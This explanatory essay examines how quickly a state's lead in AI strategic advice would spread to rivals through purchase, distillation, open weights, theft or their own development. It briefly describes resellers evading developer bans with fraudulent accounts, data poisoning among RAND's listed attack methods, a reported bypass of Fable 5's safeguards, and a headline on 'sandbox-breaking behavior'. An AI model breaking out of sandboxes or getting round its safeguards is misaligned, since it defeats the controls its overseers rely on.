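# How quickly superior strategic AI would spread to rival states

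## What is an AI advisory lead, and how can a rival state close it?

A strategic AI advisor is an AI system that gives a state's leaders forecasts, analysis of rivals and plans of action. A state has an advisory lead over a rival while it is using clearly better AI advice than that rival. Sanctions, treaties and wars depend partly on guesses about what other leaders will do, so a government that guesses better than its opponents could get more of what it wants from them. The value of a lead depends heavily on how long it lasts. A ten-year lead could reorder relations between states, while a four-month lead might end before ministers had learned to trust the system.

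Some leaders already consult chatbots. In December 2025 Donald Trump reportedly asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would celebrate. The story comes from one unnamed person at the meeting who spoke to TIME, and Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*, a Romanian news item that relays it, adds that nothing in TIME's account shows Grok recommending the capture. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a dispute over who should attend cabinet meetings, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups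 are betting on AI to predict the future*. A full strategic advisor would do much more than these systems do.

### One decision, from question to advice

Suppose a rival has moved troops to the border of a small ally of the lead state (the state with the better AI). The lead state's head of government is thinking of threatening to cut the rival's largest banks off from the lead state's financial system, and wants to know whether the threat would work.

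The advisor's first job is to turn this into questions with checkable answers, such as whether the rival will pull its troops back fifty kilometres within thirty days if the threat is private, if it is public, or if there is no threat. The wording of a question can affect the answer. After Lee published the answer he got from Gemini, the legislator Na Kyung-won accused him of framing the question to get a favourable reply. A head of government who asks only how to make a threat credible will never learn that silence might work better.

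The next step is to research the smaller questions on which the answer depends, such as how much foreign currency the rival holds, what it did under earlier sanctions and which of its ministers would lose money. The best forecasting systems already work roughly this way. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from Cassi AI that writes its own sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, and has several models make the forecast. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with a similar company estimates that a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. A state's own advisor would also search intelligence files.

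Then the advisor estimates how likely each course of action is to work. In this invented case, it might give a 15% chance of withdrawal with no threat, 35% after a private threat and 25% after a public one. These are conditional forecasts (what happens if we do this?), and they are harder than ordinary ones. Governments tend to threaten sanctions when a crisis is already getting worse, so a system that only learns what usually follows such threats will count trouble that was coming anyway as an effect of the threat. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he talked to thought the systems had improved since, but not to the level of the top human forecasters.

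The advisor would also simulate the rival's reply, with one copy of the model playing the rival's leadership. *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University tried this. The AI played a believable adversary that put real pressure on the human players, but off-the-shelf models tended to produce a very rational state, with too little of a leader's psychology or a regime's politics. This is a serious fault in the case of the threat to the banks, because a real leader who fears looking weak may refuse terms that the simulated one accepts.

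The last step is a memo, which might recommend the private threat, pair it with a concession that lets the rival withdraw without humiliation, list the allies who must agree first, and name the signs that would show the forecast to be wrong, such as field hospitals moving forward. For the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, an essayist had Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, write such a memo from the National Security Advisor to the president using only public material.

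The head of government still decides. RIA Novosti's *Использование искусственного интеллекта при принятии стратегических решений* (2026), a Russian report on AI in strategic decisions, divides the work in much the same way. It has AI find weak signals, build scenarios and check assumptions, and leaves escalation and the use of force to people. Leaving these decisions to people is partly about responsibility, but there is also a practical reason. Crises sometimes need to be slowed down so that tempers can cool, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and an advisor that answers in minutes makes that harder.

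### What the systems of 2026 have shown

The evidence is best for forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting events, and that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the first comparison date from 2024 and that the questions are unlike those that decision-makers ask. I think the objection about the questions matters more for strategy, because predicting whether a certain July will be the warmest on record is very different from predicting whether a threat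 to some banks will change what an army does.

Strategy is harder to score. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The models bluffed, and their written reasoning dealt at length with what the opponent believed. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other two models but only a third of its games with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. A head of government would want to know about a weakness of that size before relying on either model. The models played only one another, so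 the tournament doesn't show how a good human cabinet would have done.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis scenarios. However, the models picked from predefined actions, and a choice that matches the human one is not necessarily good. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that some widely used models lean towards escalation much more than others.

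Superhuman strategic advice, meaning advice reliably better than the best human advisors could give with the same information, remains a hypothesis. It is hard to test because nobody can rerun a crisis with a different decision. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying a substitute in Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. How fast such advice would spread can be studied without that result, because a rival would get it through the same routes that already spread AI models of every kind.

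### What an advisor is made of

An AI advisor is built around a model, which consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, has the model guess the next word in a passage of text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times, then has the model attempt tasks and rewards good answers. By the end, the weights hold most of what the model can do. Training a leading model takes months and many thousands of specialised chips, but the resulting files fit on a few hard drives.

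Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Answering each question also requires chips, though one cabinet's questions would usually need far fewer than training did.

Scaffolding is the software around the model: instructions, tools, memory, document search and the coordination of several copies. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes watching FutureSearch's scaffolded system estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper copies and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. Good scaffolding gives an advantage, but perhaps a brief one, since Alexander estimates that plain ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

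Many developers keep their models' weights on their own computers and sell only the answers. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and a date for publishing the weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that governments would be able to adapt the model and run it on their own systems. This appeals strongly to a ministry with secret files, because neither the files nor the ministry's questions have to leave the building.

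### The five channels

A rival without a comparable model has five channels through which to gain one.

- Purchase: the rival pays for access to the lead state's models, openly or through middlemen. The lead state can try to stop this, as the US Commerce Department did in 2026 when it put export controls on two Anthropic models and the company shut off access for everyone, an episode that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts.
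- Distillation: the rival trains its own model on the answers, reasoning or gradings of a better one. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this in February 2026, through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges with Claude.
- Open weights: the rival downloads a published model of similar ability, whatever country it comes from.
- Theft: the rival's spies or hackers copy the weights. An opinion piece from 2025, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that models still in testing are the prize, and that a thief could then distil them into smaller and cheaper ones.
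- Its own development: the rival trains a model itself, with the help of any algorithmic insights (techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train or run) that it can discover, read about or steal. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, by the count of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

The channels overlap. If Anthropic's accusation is right, part of what looks like Chinese development is distillation, and the seven-month figure reflects both. The channels also work in parallel, so the lead state has to keep all of them slow, because a rival can catch up through any one.

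### Two ways to measure a lead

A rival that obtains a model still needs time to turn it into advice its leaders use. During this absorption time, it must install chips, connect secret files and persuade officials to read the results. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, gets summaries on foreign policy from AI, but he said in November 2026 that the state cannot simply put confidential information into commercial programs and needs a secure way to work with them, as Cotidianul's *Nicușor Dan a explicat cum îl ajută inteligența artificială la Cotroceni* reports. The lead state has an absorption time too, so its lead begins only when its own leaders start to use the system.

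The fixed-level lead is the time from the lead state's first use of a given level of ability to the rival's first use of the same level. The rolling lag is how many months the rival stays behind the frontier while both states keep advancing. An invented example with dates shows how the two measures differ.

A company in the lead state finishes model A on 1 January 2026, and the country's leaders begin to use it on 1 April. The rival downloads an equally good model on 1 August and takes two months to absorb it, so its leaders have the same level of advice from 1 October. The fixed-level lead was six months, which is the seven months between the two models, plus two for the rival's absorption, minus three for the lead state's own. That lead ends on 1 October, but the lead state's leaders switch to model B the same day.

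| Date | In use in the lead state | In use in the rival state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Model A | An older model |
| 1 October 2026 | Model B | The equal of A |
| 1 April 2027 | Model C | The equal of B |

The rival has matched the leader's model from last spring but is still six months behind, because the leader has kept improving. If both sides keep up this pace, the rival will match each of the leader's models six months after it appears and will stay six months behind the newest one.

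A similar case came in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reports that the estimate was based on the model performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Any government could now download a model with roughly GPT-5's level of ability, though the American frontier had since advanced.

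Which measure matters depends on the decision. Some level of ability is probably enough to work out how long the rival's banks could survive on their reserves, and once both states have reached it, a better model adds little. The rolling lag matters for bluffing, because each side gains from seeing further ahead than the other. The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in ability. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with a closed model only 3.4 months older, when the best closed model scored nine points higher on the same index (60 against 51). If frontier progress speeds up, the gap in ability grows even if the lag in months stays constant. If six months of progress no longer makes a difference to the advice, a state six months behind has closed the advisory lead.

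### Why a codebreaking advantage ends differently

Of the older secret advantages, codebreaking most resembles an AI advisor, since it also helps a leader anticipate the other side. In the border crisis, codebreakers might read the rival's order to withdraw if the threat to the banks turns out to be serious. The leader would learn far more from that order than from the advisor's 35%. But the rival can end a codebreaking advantage completely by changing its codes, which it can do as soon as it suspects something and without learning to break codes itself.

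An advisory lead ends when the opponent gets similar advice. To get it, the rival has to obtain a comparable model through one of the five channels and absorb it; changing a cipher key is not enough. When the rival succeeds, the lead state keeps its advisor, and its forecasts of harvests, oil prices and the behaviour of third countries remain as good as before. It loses its advantage in dealing with the rival, whose leaders can now judge equally well whether the threat to their banks is a bluff.

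A codebreaking success lasts mostly as long as the victim fails to notice or act, so one that lasted several years does not show that a rival would need several years to match an AI advisor. The time states took to copy one another's weapons and machines is a closer guide. The history of codebreaking is more useful for judging whether a government can act on what it knows without revealing how it knows it. The two kinds of advantage can also overlap, because an AI advisor that relies on intercepted cables would lose part of its evidence as soon as the rival changed its codes, even if the rival's own AI were still far behind.

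## Which parts of a state's AI advisory system can be copied?

To copy an AI advisor that reads intercepted cables, a rival state would have to get the model and the cables separately. A full advisory system has more parts, and some are much easier to copy than others.

The base weights are the general model, which later training adapts for government advisory work. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced custom models for American security agencies, for uses including strategic planning. Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the company had adapted them to better handle classified material, intelligence documents, foreign languages and cybersecurity data.

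An AI advisory system consists of the model, the scaffolding around it, and the classified documents it searches. A state that has used an advisor for some time also has a record of what it advised and what happened next, and staff who have learned when to trust it. The company that trained the model has the algorithmic insights behind it. The sizes and times in this table are rough estimates.

| Part | Size | Location | How it could leak | How fast it goes stale | What a rival lacks without it |
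|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes | The developer's servers and secure government clouds | Hacking, or an insider who copies them | Months, as better models appear | The general ability to reason and write |
| Later training | Gigabytes as a set of changes, or as much as the base weights | Classified networks | As for the base weights | With each new base model | Skill with intelligence files and formats |
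| Scaffolding | Megabytes | Code stores of the state and its contractors | Copied code, departing engineers, published methods | Months | Memory, search and cross-checking |
| Classified documents | Terabytes or more | Many separate agencies | Spies, hacked networks, models trained on them | Hours for troop movements, years for a leader's habits | The lead state's secret sources |
| Record of advice and outcomes | Megabytes to gigabytes | The leader's office | Copied files, leaked memos | Partly with each new model | Knowledge of where the advisor goes wrong |
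| Algorithmic insights | A sentence to a large body of code | The developer's code, chats and staff | Conversation, job changes, glimpsed screens | Weeks to years | Help in building the next model |
| Staff | Dozens to hundreds of people | Government offices | Recruitment or careless talk | Slowly, but each new model has new faults | A sense of when to overrule the advice |

The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was planning to let companies train models on classified data, which the models could until then only read. Reading a file does not change a model's weights, but training on it may store part of its contents there, so a thief who copied the weights could also get some of the intelligence.

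The parts of an advisory system are also spread across many companies, and each company gives a spy another place to look. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the software platforms and cloud services around it (Fortune, 2026). By May 2026 the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that handle secret data (Breaking Defense, 2026).

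### How much the software adds

Scaffolding is among the easiest parts to copy, so it matters how much of an advisor's quality comes from it. It made a large difference in one test. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. It used two harnesses, a form of scaffolding that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

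The first harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. Astra's best scores in the two harnesses come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is just as clear at the same setting. On "high", Astra scored 54.8% in the first harness and 99.9% in the second. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the second. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above its best score in the first.

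The harness explains less of the newer model's near-perfect score than that headline suggests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes also raised the public-game score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far from perfect.

Both changes are ordinary settings that OpenAI offers to programmers. A thief who had only the weights would need to write substitute software, but OpenAI has published the idea, which can be explained in a sentence. Writing the software would probably take a competent rival weeks.

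Strategic advice may gain much less from such software. The ARC games have fixed rules and goals, as ARC Prize points out, and a player can try a move and see its effect immediately. But the head of government in the border crisis makes one threat and waits thirty days. The advice is limited mainly by what the lead state doesn't know about the other side, which a better memory for past moves won't reveal.

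Forecasting is closer to an advisor's work, but the evidence that scaffolding helps there is weaker. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces an April 2026 ranking from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. Cassi AI's scaffolded system scored 67.9, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8 without search or tools, and superforecasters scored 70.9. However, Gemini was given the crowd's forecast, which already reflected some research by other people.

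Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.4 forecast 37 events. It scored 0.080 with about 12 searches per question when it identified the information it needed before searching, and 0.088 with about 24 when it searched first. With only 37 events, such a small difference in scores could be luck.

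### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

A rival that copies a model still has to build or steal the next one. Algorithmic insights help with building, and the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines how to protect them. It extends an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights and draws on a May 2025 workshop with twenty specialists, eight interviews and the literature on past thefts. The specialists judged which methods of theft were feasible for attackers at five levels of ability, and how well defences would work. The researchers compared these ratings to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or stricter than necessary. The ratings are expert judgements, and only one of the twenty specialists had expertise in AI research.

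The study lists 44 methods of attack in nine categories, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It takes 38 of them from the work on model weights. The six new ones are drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, exploiting former employees, watching from outside a building, watching from inside, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. The workshop participants worried most about human spying. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords.

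Model weights are easier to guard than insights because they are large files that a company can keep on its servers and off its laptops. An insight may be in code, a slide, a chat message and several researchers' heads at once. A short insight can also be very valuable. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

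The researchers' plan therefore centres on compartmentalisation, which means dividing a company's secrets so that few people know more than one piece. This limits how many ideas a single spy or stolen password can reveal, even though the company can't keep every idea on one server. They illustrate this with a hypothetical researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. What she can see depends on which of the five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) applies.

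| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | She reads the whole recipe in a store open to any employee |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | The other team's leader gives her a summary |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal staff | A cleared colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer |
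| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, though with less certainty | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people hand over the summary on a physical device |

The first two security levels cost little, and many companies may already meet them. The fifth is meant to defend against attackers who could spend up to $1 billion on one operation, and it could require staff to live on site and give up some travel. The specialists agreed that compartments were necessary but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the damage to research.

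An AI advisor makes compartments harder to maintain because it is useful partly for combining files that few officials see together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI tools with broad access inside a company could show restricted material to people who aren't cleared for it. A cabinet's advisor would pose the same problem for a whole government.

A rival also needs chips, data and engineers to make use of a stolen insight. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, technique mattered far more. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach one modest score fell fifty-fold. This suggests that stolen insights would shorten a fixed-level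 lead more than the rolling lag, because the rival could match an old model with little computing power but would still need vast amounts to match the newest. The data end in March 2025, so the shares may have changed since.

### The weights without the documents or the record

Suppose the rival in the border crisis has stolen the weights of the lead state's advisor, including the results of later training, and has the chips and software to run them. It doesn't have the lead state's classified documents or record of past advice.

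The stolen model's knowledge stops where its training data end, so the rival has to supply newer information. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much newer information helps a forecasting system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On questions from prediction markets, searching for recent information improved the system's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085 (lower is better). The rival can buy news, so it can close that gap quickly. Secret files might help further, but the experiment didn't test them.

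With the same weights and the same public sources, the rival can answer many questions as well as the lead state can:

- How would a fall in oil prices affect the small ally's budget?
- Would a neutral neighbour's parliament vote for sanctions?
- How did similar threats to banks turn out in the past?

A rival state can answer some questions better than the lead state can. For example, it can look at its own banks' accounts to judge how long they would survive without foreign currency, while the lead state has to estimate this without seeing the accounts.

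The rival does worse when the answer is in the lead state's files, such as whether the ally has privately said that it would accept a compromise, or whether the lead state's finance minister has refused to sign the order against the banks. The stolen model will still produce a fluent answer with a probability attached, but it will be a guess from public evidence. The rival also can't see what the lead state has learned about it, such as which of the rival's ministers' phones the lead state is tapping.

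A rival that copies the weights without the record of past forecasts also may not know how to correct the advisor's errors. Suppose the lead state's staff have compared 200 old forecasts with what happened and found that threats the advisor gave a 70% chance of working worked only half the time. They now treat a 70% forecast as 50%. The rival gets the same 70% forecast from the same weights, believes it, and makes a threat it should have dropped.

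The rival could rebuild part of this record. Some faults are already public knowledge. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, and published ways to correct for it. The rival could also test the stolen model on past events, using only those that happened after its training data ends, because the data might contain the outcomes of earlier ones. A few months of such events would be enough to check its thirty-day forecasts. Five-year forecasts, such as whether an alliance will last, would take longer to check than the model is likely to stay in use.

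The knowledge of experienced staff may be even harder to rebuild, as unwritten know-how was in some weapons programmes. But the lead state can also lose this knowledge. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements left out Anthropic after a dispute over safety restrictions, and that other companies' models were to replace Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Officials who had learned Claude's faults would have to learn those of its replacements.

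### The rival has intelligence of its own

A rival that stole the weights could give the model its own secret files, which is a strong objection to the idea that classified documents protect the leading state's advantage. A large rival also has spies and intercepted messages. If it collects far more than its analysts can read, a good model might even help it more than it helps the leading state.

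The rival's files would still lack some of the information in the lead state's, because each government knows its own plans and has to guess the other's. In the border crisis, a rival with a spy in the lead state's cabinet could know that the threat to its banks is a bluff, and might then get better advice from the stolen model than the lead state gets from the original. If the rival had poor sources, the lead state would keep an advantage after the theft, but it would be the same advantage in spying that it had before either side used AI, so it shouldn't count towards the advisory lead.

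The lead state may keep a head start for a while in connecting its files to the model. The rival's agencies have to put their files into a form the model can search and agree to share them, and the stolen model may need further training on the rival's language and reports. These steps add to the rival's absorption time. If the agencies refuse to share their files with one another, the rival's leaders could have the lead state's model and still get advice based mostly on public news.

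## What can a rival buy, and how long does withholding a model delay it?

Buying is the simplest channel, because the customer needs neither chips nor engineers who can run a model. A ministry opens an account, sends its questions and pays for each token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the company's newest models at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If the model reads 100,000 tokens of news and old treaties about the border crisis and writes a 5,000-token memo, the bill is $1.

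Allied and neutral states can buy access openly. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a government in a supported country can connect it to its own documents. Once the model goes on sale, the lead over these states shrinks to little more than the time they need to put it to use. A rival state faces more obstacles, but it can get around many of them.

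### Sales bans and the resale trade

American AI companies refuse to serve some countries. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, though RTÉ noted in September 2025 that some people there reach American chatbots through VPNs, which hide a user's location. That month Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The rule applies to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. Anthropic admitted in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from such regions had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries.

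A resale trade gets around these bans. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how it works. Routing services such as OpenRouter are ordinary businesses that pass customers' requests to many models, and the company running the model may see only the router's name. Transfer stations resell access that the developer hasn't authorised. They send requests through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore, and replace accounts as developers close them. One of them, CloseAI, lists the cost of bans among its operating expenses. The busiest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has made over 50,000 sales.

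The bans seem to do a poor job of blocking access. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy organisation SCSP, reports that Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The operators allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, more than seven months after the ownership rule took effect. These figures are Anthropic's own, and nobody has verified them independently. The alleged aim was to train another model, which takes far more traffic than getting advice does. A ministry sending a few hundred questions a day would be much harder to notice.

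New models also reach these customers quickly. CNAS reports that MiniMax, another Chinese company, was allegedly extracting answers from Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A government that already had accounts with a transfer station could probably switch as quickly. If a model is on general sale, a regional ban might therefore delay a rival with such accounts by a day, and a rival that still had to find a reliable reseller by a few weeks.

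### How long developers hold models back

Withholding a model from general sale is a stronger obstacle, because resellers then have far fewer accounts to exploit. Anthropic released several models in stages in 2026. The dates below come from its *Project Glasswing* (2026), *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Covered Models*, and from the safety document it published with Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
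|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations, for defensive cybersecurity |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Approved partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, after a US export-control order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again |
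| 31 August | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The public (Fable) and approved partners (Mythos) |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public (Fable) and approved partners (Mythos) |

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview 42 days after its own staff got the model, and by then many partners had been using it for several weeks. Another 63 days passed before the public could buy Fable 5, a later model of the same class. A rival limited to models on general sale therefore waited 105 days from the first internal use. The wait for a model equal to Mythos Preview may have been shorter, since another company could have sold one sooner.

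For most uses, Anthropic has since dropped the stage in which only partners have the model. It now releases Fable and Mythos together, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic answers the blocked requests with older models. A question about whether a threat to some banks would make an army withdraw shouldn't trigger either filter, so someone who wants strategic advice gets nearly the same model from Fable as an approved partner gets from Mythos.

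OpenAI held back the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but those limits would do little to weaken its advice on diplomacy. Google restricted initial access to all of Gemini 4 Argon that month, which would delay a rival looking for advice as well as one looking for software flaws.

Governments can withhold models too. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

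The public got Fable 5 back after 19 days. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, so their head start over foreign users of Fable 5 was at most five days. The order had delayed the lead state's own organisations almost as long as it delayed anyone else. Better identity checks might change that, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. But transfer stations already deal in false identities. Users also had a substitute that week in GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that it was drawing comparisons with Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic uses to answer cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks.

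How far companies' internal models usually run ahead of the ones they sell is harder to estimate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after first using it internally, but this is one case from one company, and the count starts from an early version that was still changing. Anthropic's engineers also used Fable 5.2 before its release, but Anthropic didn't say in the announcement for how long. Calendar time may also understate the gap in ability. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its releases, so 42 days with that model could be a bigger advantage than 42 days with a minor update.

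The lead state's leaders don't automatically benefit from this gap. Government organisations received Mythos Preview before its release to test it for dangers, not to plan policy with it. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece warned that Chinese hackers might come to know more about unreleased American models than American national security leaders do. In June 2026 Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The stated purpose is still testing, but officials who already have a model on their computers could start preparing it for other work.

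### Why a bought service makes a poor advisor

If the rival's finance ministry asks a model in the lead state how long its banks could survive without foreign currency, the seller learns what the ministry is worried about. The seller learns more from any documents the ministry attaches. Even a sudden rise in questions about the lead state's small ally could be a warning.

For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps questions and answers for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems check them for harmful content. Some business customers dislike this, so Anthropic temporarily lets eligible customers use Fable without storing their data, though it may withdraw the option. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned replacement that keeps the monitoring data in a cloud the customer controls. OpenAI has announced a safety-check system that doesn't retain prompts, according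 to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

These arrangements may satisfy a bank, but a rival government would have to trust a company in the lead state to follow them. The model has to read the rival's questions, and it does so on computers that the rival can't inspect. CNAS notes that American law restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' content, but few security services would let a cabinet rely on that law during a crisis with the United States.

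Buying access through a transfer station hides who is asking, but the model's host still sees the questions, and the reseller may too. Some of this traffic runs over China Telecom and China Unicom, which Chinese law requires to cooperate with the security services. That may not matter much to a Chinese ministry, but a third country's ministry using the same route could expose its questions to both China and the United States.

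The seller can also cut off the service. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its release because of an order that took effect immediately. A lead state could time such an order for the week of the border crisis, when the rival's leaders would have little chance to connect another model and learn its faults.

The seller could also change the model, which would be harder for the rival to notice. Anthropic already sends some Fable requests to an older model, and says that it tells the user. A hostile seller could secretly do the same to accounts it suspected of belonging to the rival's government, or even give them advice that favors concessions. The rival would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary bad forecast, especially about events that happen only once.

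The rival could reduce these risks by changing the names of the countries, dividing a problem among several accounts, or asking about ten similar crises of which only one is real. Many useful questions are general ones that a historian or an investor might also ask, such as how earlier governments coped when they lost access to foreign banks. CNAS found that transfer stations mix their customers' traffic so thoroughly that the companies running the models can't reliably distinguish its patterns from normal use. The rival could then use an open-weight model on its own computers to combine the general answers with its secret files.

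Questions about the decision itself are harder to disguise. Whether the small ally will give way depends on who leads it, what they have promised their voters and where the troops are. Including these details makes the question easy to recognise even under invented names, but leaving them out makes the answer much vaguer. A cautious rival would probably pay for access to a model for background research and want its own copy of a model for the final advice.

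### What a wholly secret advisor would cost

The lead state could stop rivals from buying its best model by never selling it to anyone. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it had no plans to release it generally, but two months later it began selling a model of the same class.

A company that made no such sales would need another source of money. CNAS puts the cost of leading training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites an Epoch AI projection that it will exceed $1 billion by 2027. If a head of government's staff asked 10,000 one-dollar questions every day, they would pay only $3.65 million a year, so the state would have to fund the model directly, as it funds weapons. A rich state could afford this, but other companies would still earn money from customers and spend it on better models. Once one of those models overtook the secret advisor, keeping the advisor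 secret would no longer protect anything of value.

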